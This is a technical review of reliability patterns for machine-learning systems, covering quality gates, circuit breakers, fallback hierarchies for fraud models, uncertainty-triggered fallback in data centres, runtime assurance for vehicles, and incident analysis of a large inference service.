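| Threshold | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 105 | 16.2 |
| 0.62 | 537 | 3.6 |
| 0.70 | 2,076 | 0.4 |

At a threshold of 0.62, the gate catches 98% of the failures, but nearly three quarters of the questions it blocks are false alarms, because failures are much rarer than good cases. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 avoids 432 false alarms and lets through 12.6 more failures. The lower setting is better unless a missed failure does more than about 34 times as much harm as a false alarm. A wrong answer about a missed mortgage payment might be that harmful, but one about opening hours probably isn't.

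Better detectors have the same problem when failures are rare. If Sinha's judge had the same error rates on this chatbot's answers, it would catch 134 of the 200 failures but also flag 686 good answers.

A fault is much easier to detect when it affects every question at once. The average score of 100 independent questions has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a fall from 0.78 to 0.74 would stand out in the average even though it would be undetectable in any single score. A team can use a lenient threshold to block individual questions and a strict one to raise an alarm when the average falls.

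The average is also a better signal for the circuit breaker. With the threshold at 0.62, the gate wrongly blocks about one good question in 18. If the breaker counted every block as a failure, it would open about once a minute on a chatbot that gets three questions a second, even with nothing wrong, and customers would get prepared responses for 30 seconds each time.

### Typed interfaces and semantic validators

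A typed interface specifies the format of each message. If the chatbot requests an exchange rate from another program, the interface might require two three-letter currency codes, a positive number and a time. If a field is missing, the receiver gets an error immediately instead of a strange answer several steps later. Paul and Nandy used Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against such a specification while the program runs.

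The paper describes an incident that this pattern is meant to prevent. A confidence threshold of 0.85 was sent from a Python program to a TypeScript program and came back as 0.85000000000000001. A check for exact equality then failed, and the system silently dropped 23% of its results. The paper attributes the failure to a loss of precision, which is puzzling because both decimals represent the same value in standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. The program may have compared them as text or in another number format. If so, an interface that converted the field to a standard 64-bit number would have prevented the failure, but one that only declared it as text would not have.

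A message can pass a type check and still have the wrong meaning. In the re-indexing case, a check on type and length would have accepted vectors from either embedding model, but a declared type that included the model's name would have caused an error on the first question. A typed interface therefore catches more errors when its designers include more of a message's meaning in the types.

Semantic validators check the meaning of data. An exchange rate of 1,000 dollars to the pound is a valid number, but a validator that knows the usual range would reject it. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) gives an example from software in which language models write code to process data. A mistake in combining two tables can pair every row of one with every row of the other. With 1,000 customers and 1,000 payments, the result has a million rows, all with sensible column names and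 types, and a simple rule about the number of rows catches the error. A language model that saw the row count might also notice, so the paper goes too far in claiming that none would notice this error in its own output. The rule is still useful because it takes almost no computation and can catch errors that the model misses.

A range check will not catch yesterday's exchange rate, which is wrong but plausible. It needs another rule, such as a limit on the age of the data, and somebody has to think of that rule. Validators for free text are even less reliable. One of Paul and Nandy's validators checks whether an answer addresses the user's question, which is close to what their factual-consistency gate does. The two patterns may therefore catch many of the same failures, and adding their catch rates would overstate the protection.

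### Component isolation

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, shows how one slow component can stop the others. The average number of connections in use, *L*, equals the rate at which requests arrive, λ, multiplied by the time each one takes, *W*:

$$L=\lambda W.$$

If the chatbot looks up 20 exchange rates a second and each lookup takes half a second, it uses 10 connections. If each lookup slows to 10 seconds, it needs 200. If all components shared a pool of 100 connections, the lookups would take nearly all of them within about five seconds, and the retriever would fail even though nothing was wrong with it. If the lookups were limited to 30 connections, some customers would get no exchange rate, but the chatbot could still answer other questions. Engineers call such limits bulkheads, after the walls that divide a ship's hull.

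Isolation can leave capacity idle. The retriever cannot use the lookup's spare connections during a busy hour, even if the lookup is using only 10 of its 30. Isolation also fails when components share something the limits do not cover, such as a database or model supplier. It does not stop wrong content either, because wrong content does not use extra connections.

### The fault-injection experiment

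To measure the patterns, Paul and Nandy built a test system with six components: a program that routes questions, a retriever, a program that reorders the retrieved documents, a language model, a tool executor with four tools, and an orchestrator. They created 23 fault scenarios, one for each failure mode in their taxonomy. In one, they silently swapped the embedding model, and in another, they added delays in steps of 200 milliseconds. They ran each scenario 100 times with each pattern and 100 times without it.

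| Pattern | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | The failure reached 0.4 components on average, down from 3.8 | Under 2 ms per request, plus 30 seconds of prepared responses after it opens |
| Quality gates | Caught 73% of silent degradation | A median of 120 ms per request |
| Component isolation | Blast radius, the share of concurrent requests affected, fell from 78% to 28% | 18% more peak memory |
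| Semantic validators | Caught 81% of errors in meaning that passed format checks | 80–150 ms |
| Typed interfaces | Prevented 92% of integration failures | 5–15 ms at each boundary |

Using three or more patterns cut the mean time to recovery by 71%, from 28.7 minutes with unstructured monitoring alone to 8.4 minutes.

Passing through the gates, the validators and five typed boundaries in sequence would add roughly 225 to 345 milliseconds to a request. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot would hardly notice, but the same delay could be too much for a card payment in a shop. For services that must respond quickly, Paul and Nandy suggest running the gates in the background. The gates can then alert an engineer to a bad answer, but only after the user has received it.

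The effects are large, and the patterns plausibly help, but how much they would help another service is much less certain. Paul and Nandy tested one system under controlled conditions and describe their figures as indicative. They also took the faults from the same taxonomy they had chosen the patterns to address, which favours the patterns. Artificial faults can be misleading, as Sinha's detectors were nearly perfect on the errors he created himself but useless on many real ones.

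Paul and Nandy report that the gates caught 73% of silent degradation, plus or minus 6 points. Because they repeated the same 23 faults 100 times, that margin mostly reflects how consistently the system responds to those faults, not how it would respond to new ones. They also do not report a false alarm rate. A gate that blocked every answer would catch all silent degradation, so the 73% alone is not enough to judge whether the gates were worth having.

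Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their baseline was also weak. They compared the patterns with monitoring alone, although many production teams already retry failed calls after increasing waits. In a small simulation in *Resilient Microservices*, Mohammad (2025) sent 200 requests a second to a service whose response time rose from 300 to 1,500 milliseconds. When clients retried after increasing waits that were the same for everyone, 17% of requests failed. Adding a random variation to the waits, so that clients did not all return at the same moment, cut the failures to 6%. Limiting the number of retries and adding a circuit breaker cut them to 3%. Most of the improvement came from better retries. This was one brief simulation of one kind of fault, but it suggests that a comparison without any retries may overstate the patterns' benefit.

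It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from combining patterns. Paul and Nandy write in the paper that no single pattern addresses more than 40% of failure modes, which would be nine of the 23. Their workshop slides instead give 40% as the largest reduction in MTTR from any one pattern. The two measures can differ, because a pattern that dealt with only a few failure modes could still cut the average recovery time a great deal if those failures took longest to repair. The slides also refer to "matched incident cohorts" and baseline deployments, whereas the paper describes only the test system and says that no experiment took place in live production. The evidence is therefore clearer for each pattern's own effect than for the combined 71%.

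### Evidence from other reviews

Mohammad's simulation is part of a review of 26 studies on recovery in microservices, which are applications made of many small services that call one another over a network. Most ML-enabled systems are similar at the level of calls and connections. The studies generally support the patterns, with some qualifications. A circuit breaker with too tight a threshold reduces how much work a service completes, and isolation limits how far a failure spreads but leaves resources unused. Mohammad concludes that the gain depends more on the context than on the mechanism. Some of his references credit works to the wrong people, so the review is a better guide to the trade-offs than to exact figures.

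Retries can also do harm in model services. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of switching between model suppliers during a failure, observed a retry storm in which many clients retried against the backup supplier and competed for its limited quota. Clients also need random waits between retries and a limit on how many requests they send to the backup, because a breaker in front of the failed supplier would not prevent such a storm alone.

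Research on ML-enabled systems has paid the patterns less attention. *Architectural tactics to achieve quality attributes of machine-learning-enabled systems* (Indykov, Strüber and Wohlrab, 2025) reviews 206 sources and identifies 16 tactics, meaning design decisions that improve a particular quality. Only two are for reliability: keeping versions of data so that a team can return to an earlier one, and including a human expert in the system. None of Paul and Nandy's five patterns appears by name. Of the 37 sources that Indykov and colleagues searched for desirable qualities, only one mentioned resilience.

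This reflects the literature more than the patterns themselves. The review excluded non-academic sources and work on systems without machine learning, though engineers have written about circuit breakers there for years. Indykov and colleagues also accept that their list may be incomplete, and one engineer who checked it asked why code versioning was missing. *Extracting Design Patterns from Mined Component Models of ML-Enabled Systems* (Eriksson, Olausson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, used both academic and non-academic sources and found 14 patterns in 49 system designs.

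The 2025 review is more useful on side effects. It identifies seven further tactics that developers adopt for other reasons but that also tend to improve reliability. One is containerisation, which packages a component with everything it needs to run. This gives the component a consistent and separate environment, but uses more computing resources and creates new security risks. Indykov and colleagues recorded an effect if even one source reported it, so a designer can use their table to identify possible trade-offs but not to judge how large they are.

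### Monitoring for drift and answer quality

The five patterns mostly check one call or message at a time, so they can all miss drift. During drift, the link between payments and fraud slowly changes, but each payment still looks normal and the model's score is still valid. Detecting drift requires monitoring over days or weeks.

Tracking a model's accuracy is the obvious way to detect a failure, but the correct answers often arrive late. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer disputes it a month later. Until then, it can watch for changes in the model's inputs and scores, though these don't prove that the model has failed. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies on monitoring, describes a retailer whose model predicts which customers will leave. An alarm goes off when page visits by younger users suddenly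 drop. If an advertising campaign for older shoppers has changed the mix of visitors, the retailer can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how young customers behave, the model needs retraining. If a change in the pipeline has corrupted the data, retraining would teach the model from errors.

The statistics look the same in all three cases, so engineers can tell them apart only by checking other information, such as the pipeline's error logs, the age of the data and the dates of marketing campaigns. Leest and colleagues found that teams often keep such knowledge in chat messages and private notes, where the engineer who receives the alarm may not find it.

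Averages can also hide failures. Suppose the fraud model's accuracy falls from 95% to 60% in a country that makes up 2% of payments. Overall accuracy drops by only 0.7 percentage points, which could look like ordinary variation, so the bank needs to measure accuracy separately for each country. But each added measurement can raise false alarms. With 100 independent measurements, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, the team would see at least one false alarm on 63% of days.

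A team can test a chatbot without waiting for correct answers by sending it a fixed set of questions every hour and comparing its replies with known answers. This check would probably have exposed the embedding mismatch on the first day. It covers only the topics in the set, so the team also needs to read a sample of real conversations.

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 practitioners, 77% of whom monitor their systems in production. Of all respondents, 47% use automated methods, 19% monitor by hand and 9% rely on feedback from users. About three quarters of those who monitor had met problems in production, compared with roughly half of those who do not. Monitoring may reveal problems that would otherwise be missed, or teams may start monitoring after something goes wrong. The difference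 could also be partly chance, because the group without monitoring had only about 20 people.

Many respondents who described difficulties mentioned the extra work, including fatigue from false alarms, and trouble setting alert thresholds. Most of the sample came through LinkedIn and other social media, and over a third lived in Pakistan, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

About 40% of the respondents said that finding and fixing a problem takes three days or more. Three days is about 150 times the 28.7 minutes that Paul and Nandy's test system needed without their patterns. The comparison is rough, because the survey covers problems such as declining accuracy, which may require new data and retraining. Paul and Nandy also knew which fault they had injected, whereas an engineer who receives an alarm must first work out whether anything is wrong.

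## What should happen when the model cannot be trusted or reached?

Requests keep arriving while engineers work out what has gone wrong. If the bank's fraud model becomes unreliable or stops responding, customers will still be trying to pay by card, and the bank needs another way to decide which payments to approve.

### A ladder of fallbacks

Designers can prepare several fallbacks and order them so that each one generally does less than the one before it but depends on fewer working parts.

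| Rung | In the fraud check | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Scores the payment using every feature | The whole pipeline |
| Reduced model | Scores it without the card's history | Serving software and the remaining data |
| Rules | Approve small payments in the card's home country | The payment record |
| Cached or default answer | Reuse this morning's risk rating for the card | A stored copy |
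| Human | An analyst phones the customer | Staff, a telephone and time |
| Refusal to act | Decline the payment and explain why | Almost nothing |

The order is approximate. An analyst may judge a single payment better than the model does, but not within a second or for thousands of customers at once. Some designs also move up the order instead of down. In *The Case for Uncertainty-Governed Predictor Hierarchies in ML for Systems*, Zarkos, Stojkovic and colleagues start with a fast, easily understood decision tree and pass cases where its prediction is uncertain to a slower, more accurate neural network.

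When a component fails, the service should use the best fallback that does not depend on it. If the database of card histories fails, that fallback is the reduced model. If the serving software crashes, a reduced model on the same servers is lost too, so the payment application needs its own rules.

A default answer needs care because other software will act on it. In the Cloudflare outage, the old proxy returned zeros, which websites' blocking rules treated as real bot scores. A separate code for "no score available" would have let each site choose how to respond.

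### Fallback models at a payments company

Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference*, describe a ladder they built at Trustly, a payments company. Trustly's fraud models use Open Banking data, which are account records that customers allow their banks to share with other firms. The company connects to more than 99% of US financial institutions, and an outage at any of them can remove part of a model's input. The design covers four types of failure:

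- **Missing data.** If a data provider is down, the service switches to a version of the model trained without the group of features that the provider supplies.
- **Corrupted data.** Once someone has flagged a feature group as unhealthy, requests go to a model that does not use it.
- **An unavailable model.** The service may retry in case the fault is momentary, then use any other model that responds. If none does, a small model inside the main payment software scores the payment.
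- **Spikes in delay.** A big football game can bring a rush of payments that makes some answers late. Most still arrive on time, so the service retries the late ones and keeps the rest of the traffic on the main model.

Retries use up time that a fallback may need. In an example from Polleti and colleagues, the client waits 300 milliseconds and the service abandons each attempt after 100. Three failed attempts leave no time for a fallback unless it is already running in parallel. Running every fallback in parallel would waste computing power, so they suggest doing it only for requests such as large payments, where a missed fraud costs most.

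The number of possible fallback models also grows quickly with the number of feature groups. Three groups allow six smaller combinations, three with two groups and three with one. The paper gives the maximum for *N* groups as *N*!, but the correct count is 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 2, and the two formulas only happen to agree for three groups. Ten groups would allow 1,022 fallback models, which is far too many to maintain, so the paper recommends measuring the candidates and dropping any whose performance a simpler one can match.

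Polleti and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a model finds fraud without flagging honest payments. The weakest reduced model scored about 9% below the main model, and the small built-in model scored about 58% below it. They say that fewer than one payment in ten million reaches the built-in model. Even at ten million payments a month, that is less than one a month, so normal operation gives the company little evidence of how the built-in model behaves under load. The paper doesn't report fraud losses during outages with and without the fallback models.

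Its main argument is that fallbacks are more predictable than robustness training. If a fallback model never uses a feature group, a failure in that group cannot affect the model's score, and the team can measure the model's accuracy beforehand. With a single model trained to tolerate bad inputs, the team cannot know how far accuracy will fall. Robustness training also doesn't help when the model is down or slow.

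The argument is convincing for corrupted data, since nobody can list every form that corruption might take. It is weaker for missing data, because a team can remove a feature group from a test set and measure how well a single model performs without it. Polleti and colleagues did not make that comparison. Their prediction also assumes that fraud stays the same during the outage, but thieves may exploit the outage if they learn that a bank has lost a data source. A reduced model helps with corrupted data only after someone has noticed the corruption.

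*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US National Academies committee, gives another reason to keep several models. A single model built to withstand every shift in its data may be so conservative that it performs poorly. The committee expects mixing models or switching between them to work better, though this is a judgement about where research should go rather than an experimental result.

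### When is an answer too uncertain to use?

Errors and timeouts are enough to show that a model is unreachable, and a circuit breaker can then switch the system to a fallback. Deciding whether to distrust an answer that arrived on time is harder, because it requires estimating how likely the answer is to be wrong.

Let *p* be that probability, *C*<sub>e</sub> the cost of a wrong answer and *C*<sub>f</sub> the expected cost of using the fallback. If correct answers cost nothing, using the model costs *pC*<sub>e</sub> on average. The fallback is therefore cheaper when

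$$p\,C_e > C_f, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{C_f}{C_e}.$$

If an error costs 100 and the fallback costs 8, the threshold for using the fallback is an error probability of 8/100 = 0.08. Suppose the bank's model gives a payment a fraud score of 0.83 and would decline it. If the score is accurate, there is a 0.17 chance that the payment is legitimate, so declining it would cost 17 on average, and the bank should spend 8 on the fallback. With a score of 0.97, declining would cost only 3 on average, so the bank should use the model's answer.

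The fallback's cost has to include its own mistakes. If phoning a customer costs *c* and the analyst is wrong with probability *q*, then *C*<sub>f</sub> = *c* + *qC*<sub>e</sub>, and the threshold becomes

$$p > q + \frac{c}{C_e}.$$

If a call costs *c* = 3 and the analyst is wrong *q* = 5% of the time, the threshold is again 0.08. It falls to 0.053 for a large payment, where an error costs 1,000, and rises to 0.20 for a small one, where an error costs 20. The threshold never falls below *q*, because the bank shouldn't replace an answer with one that is more likely to be wrong. The bank should measure *q* on the payments that reach the analysts, which may be harder than average. If the queue grows, the delay raises *c*, and the bank should send fewer payments to the analysts.

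The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 8% of the answers with an estimated 8% chance of error are wrong. The National Academies committee wants calibrated uncertainty from every learned component whose output guides a safety-critical decision.

### Three trials in data centres

In *When Machine Learning Isn't Sure*, Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues (2026) tried uncertainty-triggered fallback on three tasks in running data centres. They compared three ways of estimating uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network has a range of plausible values for each weight, so it produces a spread of predictions, and a wide spread means high uncertainty. Conformal prediction records a model's errors on a separate set of calibration examples, finds the margin that 90% of those errors stay within, and puts it around each new prediction. Gohil and colleagues gave more weight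 to calibration examples that resembled the new case. Distance-based methods measure how far an input lies from the centre of the training data.

| Task | Time available | Preferred estimate | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict memory traffic on a new server design | Minutes | Bayesian network | An engineer or a detailed simulator | Uncertainty rose from 1.2 to 15.6 GB/s on an unfamiliar server |
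| Share processors among microservices | Milliseconds | Conformal prediction | A rule based on how busy the processors are | 2–11% fewer missed performance targets |
| Choose a drive for a storage request | Microseconds | Distance | Send the request to both drives | The 99.9th-percentile delay fell by 56% |

For the server task, the researchers collected 1.2 million measurements from Google's machines and trained six conventional models on four server types. Average errors were 6.6–8.5% on those types and 56–94% on a fifth. The Bayesian network did slightly worse on the familiar types, with an error of 8.7%, and also failed on the fifth, with 47.7%. But its predictions for the fifth were spread much more widely, which would have been an engineer's cue to run a simulator instead. When the researchers trained it on only two types, it predicted two of the three unfamiliar types fairly well and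 gave low uncertainty for both. Its uncertainty therefore depended on how different a server was, not only on whether it was new. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the study covered only five server types.

Sinan, the processor-sharing model, had trained on loads of up to about 150 users. Its rate of missed performance targets rose from 5% at 200 users to over 22% at 450. The fallback rule adds 10% or 30% more capacity when processors become busy. Switching to it whenever the margin exceeded 15% of the prediction reduced missed targets by 2–11% with similar processor use. A Bayesian network reduced them by 4–16%, but the task required keeping Sinan's model. A more cautious rule running alone missed the fewest targets but allocated up to three times as much processor capacity, which is the usual reason for not running the safest fallback all the time.

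In the slides for the paper, Gohil and colleagues argue that simple rules make good fallbacks because people can understand them and because unfamiliar data harm them less than they harm learned models. This is plausible for a rule that adds processors, but a fraud rule can also go out of date, so a bank would have to check it.

Storage requests take about 100 microseconds, so most methods of estimating uncertainty are too slow. The Bayesian network needed 238 microseconds per request. Conformal prediction needed about 500 microseconds with 1,000 calibration examples, and with 100 examples it marked 99.84% of requests as uncertain. A distance calculation took 7 microseconds and flagged 5.2% of requests. The system sent those requests to both drives and used the first reply, which cut average delay by 12%. A second distance measure cut the delay by 18% but flagged 17% of requests. The tests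 used three-minute recordings of traffic that earlier researchers had altered to put the drives under stress, so the gains may be smaller in ordinary use.

The amount of computation a fallback needs also determines when it should run. A simulator that takes hours should start only after the model's prediction turns out to be uncertain. The processor rule needs so little computation that it can run alongside the model, so its answer is ready if needed.

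None of the three tasks used the cost rule derived above. Server designers choose how many gigabytes per second of error they can accept, and the storage threshold was the distance that 10% of training examples exceeded. The cost rule needs a probability rather than a distance, so a team that wanted to apply it would first have to measure how often answers at each distance are wrong.

### Runtime assurance

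Vehicles and aircraft need more than good average performance, because a single wrong action can kill. Their engineers often use runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a complex controller and a simpler, verified controller takes over before the machine leaves safe bounds. *GURU* (2026), a design for automating critical engineering work, traces this approach to the Simplex architecture that Lui Sha described in 2001.

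*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the complex controller was a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a tight turn in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed models of the aircraft and the terrain, but not of the pilot.

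The monitor has to act while the machine is still safe. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that break no safety rule now from the smaller set from which a controller can keep every rule forever. If this smaller set is *C*<sub>S</sub> and *x*(*t*) is the state at time *t*, then under the backup controller

$$x(t_0)\in C_S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t)\in C_S \quad\text{for all } t\ge t_0.$$

Suppose a car approaches a wall at speed *v* and its brakes can slow it at a rate *a*. The car is safe only if its distance from the wall is at least its stopping distance, *v*²/(2*a*), even though it breaks no rule until it touches the wall. At 20 metres per second with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 25 metres. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must apply the brakes at about 27 metres, or slightly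 earlier if the learned controller might accelerate.

This arrangement avoids the delay that robustness proofs can cause. The proof covers the monitor and the backup, so engineers can replace the learned controller without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the learned controller, because runtime assurance is meant to supplement that confidence rather than replace it.

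In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues discussed the idea as part of how to certify learned components. Their working group included engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railways. In their scheme, monitors and backups keep the system working in conditions that the model cannot handle, up to a further limit. They listed several ways to monitor a model, such as looking for unfamiliar patterns of neuron activity, but warned that these monitors were not guaranteed to be reliable.

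Four years later, the National Academies committee treated the same gap as a problem for system designers. It compared a leading image classifier's accuracy of 97.0% with the error rate of one in a billion that is common in safety-critical work, and concluded that existing machine-learning methods could not close the gap on their own. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes committee member Thomas Dietterich, who said that systems must be designed to detect when a mistake is likely and switch to a more reliable backup.

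The committee also wanted responses milder than a full switch. If a car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and move closer, or turn up its headlights, so that the next image is clearer. Similarly, the bank can ask the customer for a PIN before deciding whether to phone.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes switching, which hands control to a backup controller, from shielding, which blocks or alters a single unsafe action and leaves the learned controller in charge. A bank could shield its fraud model with a fixed daily spending limit on every card.

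A backup that intervenes too often makes the service worse even when the model is working. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem in self-driving cars, where an earlier design could respond to a missed obstacle only by stopping the car. In their version, the safety layer first sends the learned planner the constraint it broke and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the safety check and otherwise takes a verified safe action. They prove that the car's action is always safe if the check never approves an unsafe action, a safe action is always available, and the safety software operates under the conditions it was designed for.

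### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

Uncertainty estimates are most valuable on unfamiliar inputs, where they are also most likely to be wrong. If the fraud model estimates a 4% chance of error on a new kind of theft when the true figure is 30%, the cost rule keeps the model's answer, and each such payment costs 30 on average instead of 8. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* describes calibrated uncertainty as achievable in the laboratory but hard to carry over to new conditions. Conformal prediction has the same weakness because its guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration examples. It helped Sinan under unfamiliar loads, but the guarantee did not cover them.

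According to the National Academies committee, one reason novelty detectors miss new kinds of objects is that a neural network learns to represent only the features its training task requires. If a new object differs from familiar ones only in other features, the network may represent it as a familiar one, and a detector that relies on that representation will miss it. Testing with known novelties helps only if future ones are similar, which nobody can check before deployment.

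Gohil and colleagues' results show that the uncertainty estimates can still be useful. The unfamiliar server differed in ways that showed up in the inputs, and the Bayesian network's uncertainty rose sharply. But a purchase by a thief who imitates the cardholder's habits would look familiar by every measure, and so would a purchase with stale card data. A bank therefore needs some triggers that do not depend on the model, such as the age of the data, and should have analysts check a random sample of the payments that the model scores with high confidence.

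### Failures of the switch

The monitor and the switch can also fail. Delseny and colleagues show how to convert mistakes per image into mistakes per hour. If a car in a city has to recognise one obstacle a minute, a 3% error rate means 1.8 mistakes an hour. Hobbs and colleagues cite a limit in commercial aviation of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If every mistake were dangerous, the monitor and backup could miss only about one mistake in 1.8 billion to meet that standard. Most mistakes are harmless, but the calculation shows how much safety depends on the monitor and backup rather than on the model.

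Runtime assurance can be relied on only where the monitor is simple enough to verify. Altitude and speed are easy to measure, but a monitor may need a camera and another learned model to tell whether a car is still in the conditions it was designed for. The National Academies committee points out that this second model makes errors of its own. Bansal and colleagues avoid this problem for obstacles by using laser measurements and a conventional algorithm with a known limit. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the settings. The guarantee does not cover low objects far away, which limits how fast the car can safely go. No comparable formula exists for checking whether a chatbot's answer is true, so the monitors available for chatbots are much weaker.

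Copies of the same software do not work as backups, because they share the same faults. *GURU* reports that this is the main common-cause concern with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the established defence is to build the backup differently. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further problems. A Simplex design gives the learned controller freedom only within the region that engineers have certified for the backup, so a small region forces the backup to take over early. Filters that continually correct the controller's actions can make those actions alternate rapidly. A fraud check has a similar problem when the model's uncertainty hovers around the threshold for switching to the backup, and identical payments get different treatment from one minute to the next. Setting a lower uncertainty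 threshold for returning to the model than for leaving it reduces this.

### Tasks without a safe default

Bansal and colleagues' proof assumes that a safe action always exists. Stopping a car may be safe on an empty street but can cause a collision in the fast lane of a motorway, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. Declining every payment leaves customers unable to pay, while approving them all allows theft. Even Sinan could not abstain, because leaving the processor allocation unchanged could make the service miss its targets.

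Designers can often preserve a tolerable option by acting earlier. A car can travel slowly enough to stop within the distance at which its sensors are guaranteed to detect an obstacle. A bank without its model can approve payments up to a small limit, which caps the loss and lets people buy food. If every option is bad, the cost rule still applies, and the bank can choose the one with the lowest expected cost.

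Delseny and colleagues note that engineers generally use machine learning for functions that no other method performs as well, which makes a strong, independent backup hard to find. When there is no such backup and a decision cannot wait for a person, improving the model's own robustness may help more than adding another fallback.

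## What must infrastructure and suppliers provide?

Most fallbacks need a computer to run on, and a bank that rents its language model controls few of the computers involved. It depends on the supplier's servers, the cloud company that hosts them, and every update either company installs. The bank can still choose how its own software reacts to a slow server, which suppliers it combines, and when it accepts a new version of a model.

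### How a supplier serves a model

When a customer asks the bank's chatbot a question, the bank sends the question and the retrieved help articles to an endpoint, the network address of one deployment of a model. A load balancer behind the endpoint picks a running copy of the model that is healthy and has spare capacity. The inference engine, the program that runs this copy, generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The calculations run on accelerators, chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) that do many multiplications at once. Anthropic's models are each too large for a single chip, so it splits each one across tens of chips or more, and a fault in one chip can stop a whole copy.

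The engine also stores intermediate results for each request so it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text for every new token. These results take up more memory as the text gets longer, so a few very long requests can fill an endpoint's memory even when the number of requests is normal.

Long requests can also time out before they finish. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* describes cases in which the front end returned a timeout error, although the engine behind it later completed the request successfully. The customer received no result, and if their software retried the request, the accelerators had to do the same work again.

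### How retries spread an overload

Suppose an endpoint can answer 1,000 questions a second, receives 900, and then loses a fifth of its servers. It can now answer only 800, so at least 100 questions a second must fail. If each client makes up to three more attempts, the failures come back as extra traffic. Let *D* be the number of new questions a second and *f* the chance that an attempt fails. The endpoint then receives

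$$L = D\,(1+f+f^2+f^3)$$

attempts a second and answers *D*(1 − *f*⁴) questions. With *D* = 900 and 800 answers a second, *f* is about 0.58 and *L* about 1,890. Retries have more than doubled the traffic without producing one extra answer.

This is the mild version, because it assumes that failed attempts cost the servers nothing. If each one uses a fifth as much capacity as an answer, the balance becomes

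$$D\,(1-f^4) + 0.2\,Lf = \text{capacity}.$$

The endpoint now settles at about 164 answers a second instead of 800. When the lost servers return, it recovers only to about 671, because the clients' retries keep it overloaded. It could answer all 900 if the clients stopped retrying for a moment.

An OpenAI outage from before 2025 ended in a similar state. Machines that routed requests ran out of memory and dropped out of service, until the rest could not handle the traffic and the service could not recover. OpenAI attributes the outage to unusually high demand and does not mention retries, but the remedy suits both cases. Engineers limited incoming traffic, restarted the service, and let the traffic back in slowly.

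Clients can prevent much of this by limiting retries to a share of their new requests. In the example, a limit of 10% would keep the endpoint at about 750 answers a second during the fault and let it recover fully afterwards. The limit has to cover the whole chain of programs, because three programs in a row that each make four attempts can turn one request into 64. Mohammad also advises against retrying an operation that has a further effect when repeated, such as sending a payment.

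The supplier can help by refusing excess requests before they use much capacity. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* reports doing this by capping the number of tokens waiting at the load balancer and slowing down individual clients.

### 156 incidents in one inference service

That study gives an unusual view from inside a large supplier. Its three authors, who work at Microsoft, analysed 156 incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that serves language, vision and speech models. Microsoft rates severity from 0, the most critical, to 4. The sample consists of 129 incidents of severity 2 and 27 of severity 2.5, an internal label for equally harmful incidents that engineers resolved during business hours. It includes none of severity 0 or 1, and the paper does not say whether any occurred, so the worst outages may be missing.

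Two people tested a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents, and five engineers then labelled about 31 each. A second round of labelling on 31 incidents gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.00. When an incident had several causes, the engineers chose the one mentioned first in its written summary, so each cause's share of incidents depends partly on how people wrote the summaries.

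The inference engine accounted for 94 incidents (60%), infrastructure for 31 (20%), model configuration for 25 (16%) and operations for 6 (4%). Timeouts made up about 40% of the engine failures (about 24% of all incidents), and exhausted resources such as memory made up another 29%. Many failures attributed to the engine therefore happened because there was too much work for the available capacity, and a team that looked only for bugs in the engine would have missed the cause.

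The paper records the first action that worked in each incident.

| Action | Incidents | Share | Who or what carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 75 | 48% | A person decided to wait |
| Urgent change to code or configuration | 44 | 28% | People |
| More capacity | 15 | 10% | People |
| Restarting servers or moving work between them | 14 | 9% | Partly automated |
| Rerouting traffic | 7 | 4% | Partly automated |
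| Deleting a deployment | 1 | 1% | People |

Automatic alerts detected 74% of the incidents before a customer reported them, but partly automated actions resolved only 21 incidents (13%). Nearly half passed without intervention, though engineers still spent time watching them. The slowest quarter of incidents took more than about 32 hours to resolve in April and more than about 49 hours in May. The paper attributes the increase to manual repairs, of which urgent code changes took the longest.

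Streaming an answer in pieces helps prevent timeouts. It keeps the connection active, so the front end is less likely to time out on a long request. After engineers introduced this and related changes, timeout errors for one customer fell from 2.72% of requests in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. The authors chose this customer as an illustration and report similar improvements for others.

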